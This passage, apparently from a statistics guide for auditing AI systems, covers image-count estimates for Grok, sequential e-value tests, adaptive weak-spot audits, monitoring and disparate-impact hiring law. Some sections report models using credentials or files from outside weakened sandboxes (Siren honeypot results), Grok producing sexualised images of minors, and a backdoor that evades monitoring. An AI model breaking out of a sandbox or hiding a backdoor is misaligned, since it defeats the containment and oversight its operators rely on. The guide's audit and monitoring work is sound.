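This is why it matters that people checked the child images and confirmed that each person was clearly under 18. That should have removed most false flags, although a person in an AI-generated image may have no real age to check against. Each image a reviewer reclassifies changes the total by 231. Checking flagged images also can't recover those the tool missed. If the tool found only 80% of the child images, the total would be about 29,000. A spokesperson quoted in South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of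 sexualised images* called the whole sample "manually reviewed", but the organisation's own account describes manual review only for the images of children.

Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, reported a New York Times analysis of 525,000 images posted in the first week of January. One AI model identified images containing women, another identified sexual images, and reporters checked a selection by hand. The Times estimated that at least 41% of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million over nine days, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's figure was 65%. Sampling error is below one point in both samples, so it can't explain the gap. The Times counted only women and aimed for a conservative figure, while the Center counted everyone and included anyone in swimwear.

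The counts of children differ even more in relative terms. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) covered more than 20,000 images, and Google's Gemini model classified 2% of them, about 400, as showing people aged 18 or younger. A manual check of this group found 30 images of girls or young women in minimal attire, according to AI Forensics' *Flash Report*. That is about 0.15% of the sample, less than a third of the other organisation's share. The studies used different definitions and dates, so neither refutes the other, but the difference is too large to come from sampling alone.

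### What happened to the figure

Some later accounts claimed more than the researchers had. The researchers had not seen the prompts or the original photos, and said they could not assess consent. But OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the intergovernmental organisation's incident monitor, called all 3 million images "non-consensual". Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, wrote of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. But 23,000 was the middle of a range, not a minimum, and the researchers' definition included children in swimwear, which is broader than many legal definitions of abuse material.

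The figure appeared on 22 January 2026, after X had restricted the feature twice and too late to prompt the first official responses. Conger and colleagues report that governments in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States had already started investigations. Holyrood reports that Ofcom, the British media regulator, had opened its own the week before. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) attributes Ofcom's inquiry to widespread reports of deepfakes. Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on it in October.

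According to Vergnolle, the European Commission's investigation was also still open in early December, in the week that an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect. She argues that X should have assessed Grok in the annual risk reports that EU law requires from very large platforms, but none of X's reports mentioned Grok as a risk. That failure would be a breach whether Grok had produced 19,000 or 28,000 sexualised images of children.

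On 23 November, Oregon and Virginia sued several of Musk's companies under state consumer protection laws. The states argue that the companies left out standard safeguards, and Virginia's complaint adds that they marketed a "spicy mode" built to produce nudity (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). The companies' AI subsidiary replied that it had promptly tightened protections after "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool. The states' arguments are about design and marketing, so the states may be able to prove much of their case without an exact count of the images.

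## May an auditor stop early or let earlier results choose the next test?

Reliable marking is expensive, so an auditor has good reason to stop once the answer seems clear, and to spend the rest of the budget on questions the system seems likely to get wrong. But most of the error rates calculated so far hold only if the auditor fixes the number of questions in advance and draws them by a set plan. An auditor who wants to stop early or choose questions based on earlier results needs a different kind of test.

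### What repeated checking does to the error rate

Suppose the billing assistant fails on exactly 5% of questions, so the vendor's claim is true. An auditor who marks 200 answers and tests once has a 4.4% chance of wrongly rejecting the claim. If the auditor instead recalculates the p-value after every answer from the 20th onwards, and stops as soon as it is 0.05 or lower, that chance rises to about 16%. Each calculation has an error rate of at most 5%, but different samples produce a p-value that low at different points, so the errors accumulate.

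Medical statisticians have known about this for decades. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, surveyed 40 cancer trials and found that 33 analysed their results while the trial was still running, mostly without any rule for when to stop. He gave the error rates for two equally good treatments that researchers compare at regular intervals, and the stricter level that each comparison needs to keep the overall rate at 5%:

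| Number of looks at the data | Chance of a false positive if each look uses the 5% level | Level per look that keeps the total at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8% | 2.94% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.58% |
| 10 | 19% | 1.06% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.75% |

With 1,000 looks the chance is 53%, and with unlimited looks a false positive is certain.

The stricter levels can change a verdict. In one of Pocock's examples, a lymphoma trial with five looks, the last p-value was below 0.05 but above the stricter level of 0.0158, so he called the result "interesting but inconclusive".

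Checking results before a test ends requires only a slightly larger sample if the checks are planned in advance. The protocol for a kidney trial, *Comparison of two strategies for initiating renal replacement therapy*, has two interim looks, with significance levels of 0.15% and 1.81%, and a final test at 4.37%. The interim looks raised the number of patients needed for the same power from 546 to 560. An auditor who can schedule the looks in advance should probably use a plan like this. It does not cover an auditor who wants to check the results after every answer until the money runs out.

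### Wald's sequential test

The statistician Abraham Wald published a test for this situation in 1945. It compares how well two specific hypotheses explain the data so far. Suppose a vendor claims that its system answers at least 90% of questions correctly, and the auditor suspects the true figure is 70%. A failure has a probability of 0.3 if the auditor is right and 0.1 if accuracy is exactly 90%, so each failure is 3 times as likely under the auditor's hypothesis. A correct answer has probabilities of 0.7 and 0.9, so each one is 7/9 as likely under the auditor's hypothesis.

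The auditor multiplies these factors together as the answers come in. The product is the likelihood ratio. If it rises above an upper limit, the auditor rejects the vendor's claim, and if it falls below a lower limit, the auditor accepts it. For a Type I error rate α and a Type II error rate β, Wald's limits are approximately

upper limit = (1 − β)/α, lower limit = β/(1 − α)

With α = 5% and β = 20%, these are 16 and 0.21.

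*The relative efficiency of sequential tests* (Doerks, Ekström and Wang, 2026) compared Wald's test with a fixed-size test of the same power, using an idealised model in which data arrive continuously. When the two error rates were equal, Wald's test reduced the average sample size by 36% to 75%, with the largest reductions at the highest power.

### Evidence as a bet

The newer approach keeps Wald's multiplication but interprets it as a bet. The auditor starts with a stake of 1 and bets against the vendor's claim. Each failure triples the stake, and each correct answer reduces it to 7/9. If accuracy is exactly 90%, the bet is fair:

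0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 7/9 = 1

If accuracy is higher than the claimed minimum, an auditor who bets against the claim loses money on average. No rule for when to stop gives the auditor an expected profit while the claim is true, so a large profit is evidence against it. The size of the auditor's accumulated stake is an e-value, and the running series of these values is an e-process.

To reject at the 5% level, the auditor waits until the stake reaches 1/0.05 = 20. If a true claim let the stake reach 20 more than 5% of the time, an auditor who always quit at 20 would end up with more than 20 × 0.05 = 1 on average, which would be a profit from a bet that allows none. This is Ville's inequality. For a stake *E*_*t* after *t* answers,

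P(*E*_*t* ≥ 1/α at any time *t*) ≤ α

Because the cap covers the whole series, the auditor can check after every answer and stop at any time.

Three failures in a row bring the stake to 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, which is above the threshold of 20, so the auditor can reject the claim. Four failures and five correct answers are also enough if the stake has not already reached 20, since 3⁴ × (7/9)⁵ is about 23. If the audit's budget runs out when the stake is 8, the result is inconclusive, but the auditor can resume from 8 next month without any correction.

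The auditor still has to choose a good bet. A bet on 70% accuracy needs between 20 and 27 questions on average if the true accuracy is 70%. If the true accuracy is 85%, the claim is still false, but the same bet tends to shrink the stake because correct answers are too common. The bet gains in the long run only if accuracy is below about 81%. An auditor can instead adjust the bet as answers come in, but it takes data to learn which bet to make.

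### What the freedom costs

An e-value test has less power than a fixed-size test of the same length. With 20 questions fixed in advance, the auditor would reject the 90% claim at five or more failures. If the true accuracy is 70%, this happens 76% of the time, whereas the e-value reaches its rejection threshold of 20 within 20 questions only 62% of the time. The e-value test's Type I error rate over those 20 questions is about 2%, not 5%, because the 5% limit also covers false rejections at later questions, which the auditor never asks. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows that an auditor who sets a maximum number of questions can sometimes recover power by using a threshold below 1/α.

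An auditor using the e-value can also keep asking questions, with an 80% chance of it reaching 20 by question 31. An auditor who planned a test of 20 questions can't validly add 11 more after a disappointing result.

The same trade-off appears when the provider must prove that its failure rate is at most 5%. A bet that the true rate is 1% multiplies the stake by 0.99/0.95 for each good answer and by 0.01/0.05 for each failure.

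| Failures seen | Answers needed if the auditor fixes the plan in advance | Answers needed with the e-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 73 |
| 1 | 93 | 113 |
| 2 | 124 | 153 |

An auditor using the e-value needs about a fifth to a quarter more answers than with a fixed plan, but can move down the table as failures occur, which a fixed plan does not allow.

A sequential test can lose much more power when the auditor has to estimate the effect size as the data come in. In an example from *Anytime Validity is Free* (Koning and van Meer, 2025) with 100 normally distributed measurements, the test with a fixed sample size has 91% power. A sequential test has 79% if it is given the true effect size and 47% if it has to estimate it along the way.

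They also show how to avoid the loss when there is a maximum sample size. The auditor plans an ordinary fixed-size test, then tracks the probability that it will end in rejection, assuming the null hypothesis is true. Suppose the billing assistant has failed 14 times in the first 150 of 200 questions. If the true failure rate is 5%, the chance of reaching the 16 failures needed for rejection is now 72%. The auditor can't reject the claim yet, but may stop there and test it again on fresh data, using 72% as the significance level. If the auditor completes the 200 questions instead, the result is the same as in the original test.

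Auditors often want a final verdict before testing the full planned sample. *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (2026) describes a test that stops once the fixed-size test's decision is predictable enough. In a typical example, raising the maximum sample by about 2% kept the original power. For an audit with a firm budget, these methods look better than a plain e-value. E-values are more useful when the audit has no natural end or the auditor wants to change the questions along the way.

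### Choosing the next question

Changing the questions needs more justification than stopping early. *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis* (2023) warns that Ville's inequality does not by itself allow a researcher to change the later experiment. The auditor can safely change the questions if each new bet is fair given everything that has happened so far. The auditor may therefore use all earlier results to choose the next group of questions and the next bet, but must fix both before seeing the answers.

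The auditor also has to count every answer, because replacing unfavourable ones can produce false positives, and an e-value does not protect against this. Szucs (2016), in *A Tutorial on Hunting Statistical Significance by Chasing N*, simulated samples of 16 observations with no real effect and replaced the observation least favourable to the desired result with a new random one. After two such replacements, nearly 20% of the samples gave a significant result.

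Zhou and colleagues apply these ideas to audits that search for weak spots. People who test AI systems often use only 10 to 50 cases and choose each in light of the last, which leaves ordinary tests without a valid error rate. Let *V*(*S*) be the system's average score on a subgroup *S* of inputs, and *q* the minimum acceptable score. Stated exactly, the two null hypotheses introduced earlier are:

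- The model's null: *V*(*S*) ≥ *q* for every subgroup that makes up at least a share ε of all inputs.
- The auditor's null: from some point no later than question *m*, every subgroup that the auditor picks has *V*(*S*) < *q*.

The audit then works as follows:

1. The auditor uses the results so far to pick a subgroup of at least size ε, draws a random question from it and marks the answer.
2. The auditor updates the e-value against the model's null. If it reaches 20, the system fails the audit.
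3. From question *m* onwards, the auditor also updates an e-value against the auditor's null. If this one reaches 20, the system passes.
4. If neither has reached 20 when the budget runs out, the audit is inconclusive.

The auditor doesn't need a stricter threshold just because there are two tests. If the auditor is picking weak subgroups, then weak subgroups exist, so the two null hypotheses can't both be true.

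### Why the minimum subgroup size matters

Without a minimum size, a single question that the system always gets wrong would count as a weak subgroup, and almost every system would fail. Suppose refund questions are 1% of billing queries and the assistant fails on 30% of them, while every other question has a 2% chance of failure. With *q* = 90% and ε = 5%, the worst qualifying subgroup consists of all the refund questions plus others that make up 4% of queries. Its failure rate is 7.6%, so the model's null is true despite the problem with refunds.

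In another respect, the definition is stricter than it looks, because a subgroup can be any set of inputs, even one with no common theme. Assistant A always fails on the same 5% of questions. Those questions form a subgroup with a score of zero, so it violates the model's null at ε = 5%. Assistant B has a 5% chance of failure on every question and satisfies the null. A system that always gives the same result on a given question meets the model's null only if its overall failure rate is at most ε × (1 − *q*). This limit is 0.75% in the paper's main experiment, where ε = 5% and *q* = 85%. An auditor who cares only about recognisable topics should say so when defining the subgroups.

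### The experiments, and the 20 observations

For the main experiment, Zhou and colleagues simulated right and wrong answers to 448 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics instead of testing a real model. Biology and physics scores were always at least 85%, and they lowered the chemistry scores by varying amounts, to between 25% and 40% in the most severe case. They ran 100 audits for each setting, and each audit could use up to 250 questions.

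The adaptive auditor did not know which subject the system was weak in. After each answer, it retrained small neural networks to predict which questions the system would get wrong, and usually sampled from those. Of the four versions of the e-value tested, the most powerful learned what score to bet on and spread its stake over many possible starting points, so that losses from the early search did not weaken later evidence. All the adaptive versions found the weakness much more often than auditors with a fixed sampling plan.

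A second experiment used real results from a system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human experts on 88% of 2,268 items, above the 83% threshold, so a test of the average would have raised no concern. But agreement was below the threshold in 11 of the 28 categories, and as low as 58% in one. The adaptive auditor learned to sample the weak categories more often, and the version of the e-value that had done best in the first experiment again had the most power.

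According to the abstract, 20 observations can suffice, but in the main experiment, audits that ended after 15 to 25 observations came from an "oracle" auditor that already knew where the weakness was. Such small numbers are plausible in that case, as the bet on 70% accuracy showed. An auditor who has to search for the weakness will usually need more.

Twenty observations also can't produce a pass under the settings used. Zhou and colleagues prove that before question *m*, which they set at 40, no anytime-valid test of the auditor's null has more power than its Type I error rate, because the data so far can't rule out that the auditor is about to find a weakness. After that, even the boldest bet multiplies the stake by only 1/0.85 for each correct answer, so reaching 20 takes at least 19 more answers. The earliest possible pass therefore comes after nearly 60 observations, though a serious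 flaw can be found sooner.

### Why a weak auditor's pass proves little

Zhou and colleagues prove that, as *m* grows without limit, a pass certifies that the system has no weak subgroup of size ε or more if the auditor's strategy is "asymptotically consistent". This means that whenever a weak subgroup exists, the strategy eventually settles on subgroups that score below *q*. Some simple strategies qualify, such as sampling at random and using the results to build an increasingly accurate map of where the system fails.

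This result holds in the limit, as the number of questions grows, but real audits use few questions. The 5% error rate applies to the statement about the auditor's strategy and does not cap the probability that a system with a weak subgroup passes after 60 questions. That probability depends on how quickly the auditor would have found the weakness, which is usually unknown.

Suppose a system scores 30% on one subgroup that makes up 5% of inputs and 95% on everything else. An auditor who keeps sampling from all inputs will see an average of about 92%, which is above a threshold of 85%, and given enough questions will almost certainly pass the system, because the sampling is unlikely to concentrate on the weak subgroup. In the experiments, better auditors needed more observations to pass a system with no weakness, because they were good at finding the questions the system was most likely to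 get wrong.

An auditor can improve the search by combining experts' suspicions with a method that explores areas they don't suspect. To show that the search works, the auditor could plant known weaknesses in a copy of the system and report how often the same strategy finds them within the same budget. A high detection rate would make a pass more convincing, at least for weaknesses like the planted ones.

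The method assumes that the auditor draws at random from a subgroup of known minimum size. Red-team samples may not meet this assumption, because people or AI models write the prompts to cause failures, and it may be unknown how common such prompts are in real use. Zhou and colleagues accept that a failure found this way may belong to a subgroup smaller than ε, and that finding no failure is evidence only about the kinds of questions the auditor wrote.

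### Why hand-picked cases give no average

An adaptive audit can show that a weak subgroup exists, but its raw results can't give the system's overall failure rate. Suppose refund questions make up 5% of queries, and the assistant fails on 30% of them and 8% of the rest. The overall failure rate is 9.1%. An auditor who becomes suspicious and takes half the sample from refund questions will see a failure rate of about 19%.

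If the auditor recorded the probability of choosing each question, they can remove this bias by reweighting the results, as in importance sampling. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) does this for a fixed set of questions, using earlier models' results to predict which questions will be most informative. The method produces a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that has, say, a 95% chance of containing the true accuracy at every step, so the auditor can stop whenever the interval is narrow enough. Poor predictions make the intervals wider but not invalid. On some of the paper's synthetic datasets, choosing questions uniformly at random did better than the adaptive rules.

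Nobody can do this for prompts that a red-teamer picked by intuition, because the probability of selecting each prompt is unknown. An auditor who needs both a search for weak spots and an overall rate should set aside part of the budget for a separate random sample.

### Continuous monitoring

AI systems change after an audit, and so do the people who use them. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, had already used e-values to watch a system as its decisions come in. Their auditor takes one decision from each of two groups at a time, scores approval as 1 and refusal as 0, and multiplies the stake by

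1 + λ × (decision for group 1 − decision for group 2)

The auditor uses earlier results to set λ, the size and direction of the bet. If λ is 0.5, an approval for group 1 and a refusal for group 2 multiply the stake by 1.5, the opposite result halves it, and equal decisions leave it unchanged. If both groups have the same approval rate, the bet is fair. If the true gap between the approval rates is half as large, the auditor needs roughly four times as many decisions to detect it.

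To allow gaps up to a tolerance, the auditor splits the stake equally between two bets. One bet is that the first group is favoured by more than the tolerance, and the other is that the second group is. The auditor rejects the claim that the gap is within the tolerance if either bet multiplies its half of the stake by 40. The method also works on data collected for other purposes if the selection probabilities are known, though detection takes longer.

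Chugg and colleagues compared the betting test with repeating a fixed-size test on each new batch of credit, census and insurance data. The repeated tests produced far too many false positives without a correction, and the corrected versions usually took longer than the betting test to detect unfairness. In another experiment, they replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 steps. The betting test detected the change and kept its false-positive rate within the chosen limit, which even the corrected batch tests sometimes exceeded.

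Later work shows that the speed depends heavily on the size of the gap. In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026) used limits based on Wald's to audit models that predict income. With a tolerance of 5 points and a true gap of about 17, the auditor needed around 200 queries on average, compared with 4,000 for the fixed-size test, and was right in all 20 runs. When the gap was about 8 points, on a measure restricted to people who really had high incomes, the sequential auditor reached a verdict in only 20% to 30% of runs, while a fixed-size test using all 3,362 available cases was right every time. The researchers do not claim exact error rates, because Wald's limits apply to two specific hypotheses and their hypotheses cover ranges of values.

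Richter, He and colleagues (2024) extend monitoring to language models in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*. They send the same prompts to an approved model and its current version, score the answers for a behaviour such as toxicity, and bet that the scores differ. In their strictest evaluation, they removed the safety training from Llama 3 to varying degrees. With up to 2,000 prompts, the test caught almost 80% of even the smallest changes, and it raised an alarm less than 5% of the time when nothing had changed.

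Monitoring for failures also needs a steady supply of true labels. *CENTRY* (2026) describes a method by Zhang and colleagues that combines a few true labels with many synthetic ones and still caps the false-alarm rate. Regulators may be slower to adopt such tools. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) noted in April that nobody had yet used anytime-valid methods to judge whether the evidence used to govern AI systems is still sufficient.

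Continuous monitoring, like a weak search, can miss changes that rarely show up. Richter and colleagues acknowledge that their test is not designed to find very isolated changes, such as a backdoor that makes a model misbehave only when a prompt contains a secret phrase. If that phrase never appears in the monitored prompts, the auditor can keep testing indefinitely without seeing any evidence of the backdoor.

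## How are differences between groups or between versions tested?

A comparison involves two uncertain rates, so its margin of error is usually wider than that of either rate alone. In November 2026, Anthropic reported how its AI models behaved in deliberately weakened sandboxes, which are isolated environments meant to keep a program away from the rest of a computer (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for the older Mythos 5. These results are much stronger evidence that Mythos 5.2 is safer than Mythos 5 than that it is safer than Opus 5.5.

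### Two rates from separate samples

The null hypothesis of the two-proportion test is that both systems have the same true rate. If the observed rates are *p̂*₁ and *p̂*₂, from *n*₁ and *n*₂ trials, and *p̄* is the rate in both samples combined, the test statistic is

*z* = (*p̂*₁ − *p̂*₂)/√(*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂))

This is the number of standard errors between the two rates. At the 5% level, the auditor rejects the null hypothesis if *z* is above 1.96 or below −1.96. The 95% confidence interval for the difference doesn't assume equal rates, so it uses each sample's own variance:

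(*p̂*₁ − *p̂*₂) ± 1.96 × √(*p̂*₁(1 − *p̂*₁)/*n*₁ + *p̂*₂(1 − *p̂*₂)/*n*₂)

To plan a test with 80% power, the auditor needs roughly this many trials per system:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.842)² × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))/(*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

For true rates of 3.1% and 3.3%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.062/0.000004, or about 120,000 independent scenarios for each model. For 3.1% and 39%, it gives 17. The normal approximation is poor in such small samples, but Fisher's exact test, which doesn't use it, would still detect the difference 79% of the time with 20 scenarios per model.

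Anthropic's test was far closer to the second number than to the first. Two weeks after the release, the company described its weakened-sandbox test, Siren. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), Siren has 26 kinds of flawed sandbox and more than 1,700 scenarios. The figures published at the release may come from a different run, because the Siren results use other measures. But if each model faced 1,700 independent scenarios, 3.1% and 3.3% would be about 53 and 56 incidents. The 95% interval for the difference would run from 1.4 points in favour of Mythos 5.2 to 1.0 point in favour of Opus 5.5, and the test would have only about 6% power to detect a true difference of 0.2 points. The interval for the improvement on Mythos 5 would run from 33 to 38 points.

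The data therefore can't rank Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5. They could have supported a claim that the two models are about equally safe if Anthropic had set a margin in advance, such as 2 points, and run an equivalence test.

The choice of criterion matters much more than the 0.2 points. Siren separates reaching or trying to reach outside the sandbox, which Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models did in 21% to 32% of scenarios, from using what is there without good reason, which they did in 0.6% to 1.6%.

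### Two versions tested on the same inputs

Auditors can often give both versions the same inputs. This usually makes the comparison more precise, because neither version then gets harder questions than the other.

Suppose the vendor updates the billing assistant, and the auditor asks the old and new versions the same 500 questions. The old version fails on 40 (8%) and the new one on 25 (5%).

| | New version fails | New version passes |
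|---|---|---|
| Old version fails | 20 | 20 |
| Old version passes | 5 | 455 |

The 475 questions on which both versions fail or both pass can't show which is better. The evidence is in the other 25. If the versions were equally reliable, each of these would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. McNemar's test checks whether the split is too uneven for that. If *b* questions defeat only the old version and *c* only the new one,

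*z* = (*b* − *c*)/√(*b* + *c*) = (20 − 5)/√25 = 3

The exact p-value, from the binomial distribution, is 0.004. The 95% interval for the improvement runs from 1.1 to 4.9 points:

(*b* − *c*)/*n* ± 1.96 × √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*)/*n*

An auditor who ignored the pairing and ran the two-proportion test would get a p-value of 0.054 and an interval from −0.1 to 6.1 points, and might wrongly report that the data were insufficient to tell the versions apart.

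How much pairing helps depends on how often the systems fail on the same inputs. If Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 broke out of the sandbox in unrelated scenarios, pairing would not help, and the auditor would still need about 120,000. In the best case, Opus 5.5 would break out in every scenario where Mythos 5.2 did, plus a few more. About 4,000 scenarios would then be enough, which is still more than twice the number in Siren.

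To use pairing, an outsider needs the results for each input, or at least the four counts in the table. Companies usually publish only the two rates. Pogorelec also reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. The interval for this difference, calculated from the rates alone, runs from 6.0 to 10.6 points. If Mythos 5.2 found everything that Opus 5.5 found, the margin would shrink from ±2.3 points to ±1.3. Even the wider interval is well above zero, so the two rates are enough to show a difference here.

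### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

Auditors can't usually pair people from different groups in this way, so they compare groups of applicants using separate samples. The same two-proportion test works for hiring rates and for error rates, such as how often facial recognition misidentifies people of different ethnic groups. In American hiring, however, the traditional measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If an employer interviews 50% of men and 40% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.8.

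In their 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, federal agencies said they would generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. This is known as the four-fifths rule. Under the guidelines, a smaller gap could still count if it was significant "in both statistical and practical terms", and a larger one might not count if it came from small numbers and was not statistically significant.

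Courts have also used a significance test. In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), the Supreme Court considered a Texas county whose population was 79% Mexican American. Over 11 years, 339 of its 870 grand jurors were Mexican American. A random draw would have produced about 688, with a standard deviation of about 12, so the shortfall was 29 standard deviations. The Court said in a footnote that a difference of more than "two or three standard deviations" would make a social scientist doubt that the selection was random. It applied the same idea to teacher hiring a few months later, in *Hazelwood School District v. United States*. Two standard deviations correspond to a two-sided p-value of 0.046 and three to 0.003, so the phrase covers a wide range of evidence.

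The ratio measures the size of a disparity, and the test measures the evidence that it isn't due to chance, so a large disparity can have weak evidence behind it and a small one can have strong evidence. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) includes both cases in the invented examples it uses to illustrate the city's rules on hiring tools.

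| | Small data set | Large data set |
|---|---|---|
| Group with the highest rate | Hispanic, 18 of 28 (64%) | White, 412 of 797 (52%) |
| Comparison group | Asian, 10 of 24 (42%) | Black, 170 of 390 (44%) |
| Impact ratio | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| Four-fifths rule | Adverse impact | No adverse impact |
| Standard errors apart | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| p-value | 0.10 | 0.009 |
| 95% interval for the gap | −4 to 49 points | 2 to 14 points |

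The four-fifths rule flags a gap in the small data set that could easily be due to chance, but passes a gap in the large one that probably isn't. The interval is more useful than either verdict because it shows that the small data set is compatible with both no gap and a very large one.

The ratio is especially unreliable with many groups, because the auditor picks the highest rate after seeing the data. Suppose a tool selects every applicant with the same 50% probability, and each group has 100 applicants. With two groups, the ratio falls below 0.8 about 11% of the time, while with seven groups, at least one ratio falls below 0.8 roughly 70% of the time.

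A significance test has the opposite weakness in very large samples, where even a small difference can be statistically significant. If a tool selects 50% of 100,000 men and 49% of 100,000 women, the rates are 4.5 standard errors apart, but the women's rate is still 98% of the men's. A p-value doesn't measure whether a one-point gap matters, which is a legal or ethical question.

The ratio also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. If a tool passes 98% of one group and 90% of another, the ratio of pass rates is 0.92, which is above the 0.8 that the four-fifths rule requires. But the tool rejects 10% of the second group and 2% of the first, a fivefold difference.

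### US disparate-impact law in late 2026

These numbers matter legally because of disparate-impact law, under which an employer can be liable for a practice that disproportionately excludes a protected group, even unintentionally. The Supreme Court recognised such claims in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), and Congress wrote them into Title VII, the main federal law against employment discrimination, in 1991. After a claimant shows a statistical disparity, the employer can answer that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. The claimant can still win by showing that the employer refused a less discriminatory alternative.

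The federal government has largely stopped bringing such cases. In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to deprioritise enforcement of disparate-impact liability. That September, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, told its staff to close complaints based only on disparate impact.

But an executive order can't repeal a statute, so workers can still sue. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant is suing under a separate law on age discrimination, arguing that a software company's screening tools disadvantage people over 40. In May 2025, a federal judge in California allowed the case to proceed as a nationwide collective action.

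States and cities have also added their own rules. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) says these efforts are accelerating, and cites amendments to the Illinois Human Rights Act that took effect in January 2026. The amendments prohibit discriminatory uses of AI in employment decisions and require employers to give notice when they use it. For an employer in late 2026, the main legal risk from a disparity therefore comes from private lawsuits and from state and local regulators.

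### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in 2023. It allows employers to screen candidates with an automated tool only if an independent auditor has examined the tool for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the audit. According to Cen and Alur, fines can reach $1,500 per violation.

Under the city's rules, the auditor of a tool that selects or rejects people calculates the selection rate and impact ratio for each sex, each of seven racial or ethnic categories, and each of the 14 combinations of the two. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. The rules set no minimum ratio, so a tool can't fail the audit. The law requires disclosure of the results but doesn't itself attach consequences to them.

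Comparing how often each group scores above the median can miss a disparity among the highest scorers, who are often the only applicants an employer interviews. Suppose two equally large groups have bell-shaped scores with averages a fifth of a standard deviation apart. The impact ratio is 0.85 for scoring above the median but 0.66 for scoring in the top 5% of applicants.

Pooling data across employers can also hide a difference between groups. The rules let an employer rely on an audit of many employers' combined data if it contributes its own. If a tool selects 50% of both men and women at nine firms, but 50% of men and 30% of women at a tenth firm of the same size, the pooled ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.96, while the ratio at the tenth firm is 0.60.

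An auditor may leave out the impact ratio of a category that makes up less than 2% of the data, as long as the summary gives the category's size, its selection rate and the reason for leaving it out. In the city's larger example, the only ratio below 0.8 is for Native American women. The tool selected 7 of the 17, and selecting one more would have raised their ratio from 0.79 to 0.90. It makes sense not to judge a tool on 17 people, but if auditors excluded such a group every year, nobody would ever check how the tool treats it. Combining several years of data would be better, if the tool hasn't changed much.

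### What is a "statistically significant" audit?

The rules normally require historical data from real use of the tool. An employer may use test data instead, such as made-up applications, "if insufficient historical data is available to conduct a statistically significant bias audit". One of the rules' examples also refers to an employer that has "statistically significant data".

This wording doesn't make statistical sense, because only a result can be significant, not data or an audit. Cen and Alur point out that the rules specify neither a null hypothesis nor a statistical model. If the null hypothesis is that the tool is fair, an auditor who kept adding data until the audit became "significant" would eventually report bias even in a fair tool, because repeated checking produces false positives.

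Cen and Alur suggest reading the phrase as requiring the most powerful available test at a significance level fixed beforehand. A more practical reading is that the sample must be large enough to detect a disparity that matters. If the most selected group has a selection rate of 50%, an auditor needs about 385 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an impact ratio of 0.8. If one group makes up 2% of applicants, the audit needs about 19,000 applicants in total. The city could have written these sample sizes into its rules.

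Even a large employer may not have enough usable data. Cen and Alur note that auditors are not allowed to infer applicants' race or sex, so anyone who didn't state them is left out of the calculations. If the people who decline to answer differ from the rest, the audit may be biased as well as imprecise.

### How well has the city enforced the law?

Few employers have published audits. Soon after the law took effect, student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports. *Null Compliance* (2024), which reports these results, explains that a missing report doesn't prove a violation, because employers have wide discretion to decide that their tools fall outside the law. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest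 American companies by revenue.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement of Local Law 144. The review covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance checks. According to Employsome, a trade site, the city found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the state's auditors found at least 17 among the same companies. The city's hotline also misrouted 75% of test calls about hiring tools.

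Because both teams looked at the same 32 companies, McNemar's test applies. If the city's one case is among the state's 17, the teams disagreed about 16 companies, and in all 16 only the state found a problem. If both teams had been equally likely to find problems, a split this uneven would have a probability of about 1 in 33,000. Chance is therefore a very unlikely explanation for the difference, though the test doesn't show that the state was right about every company.

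DCI Consulting, which performs these bias audits itself and so benefits from stricter enforcement, reports that the city agreed to most of the recommendations.

### Twenty comparisons and the risk of a false alarm

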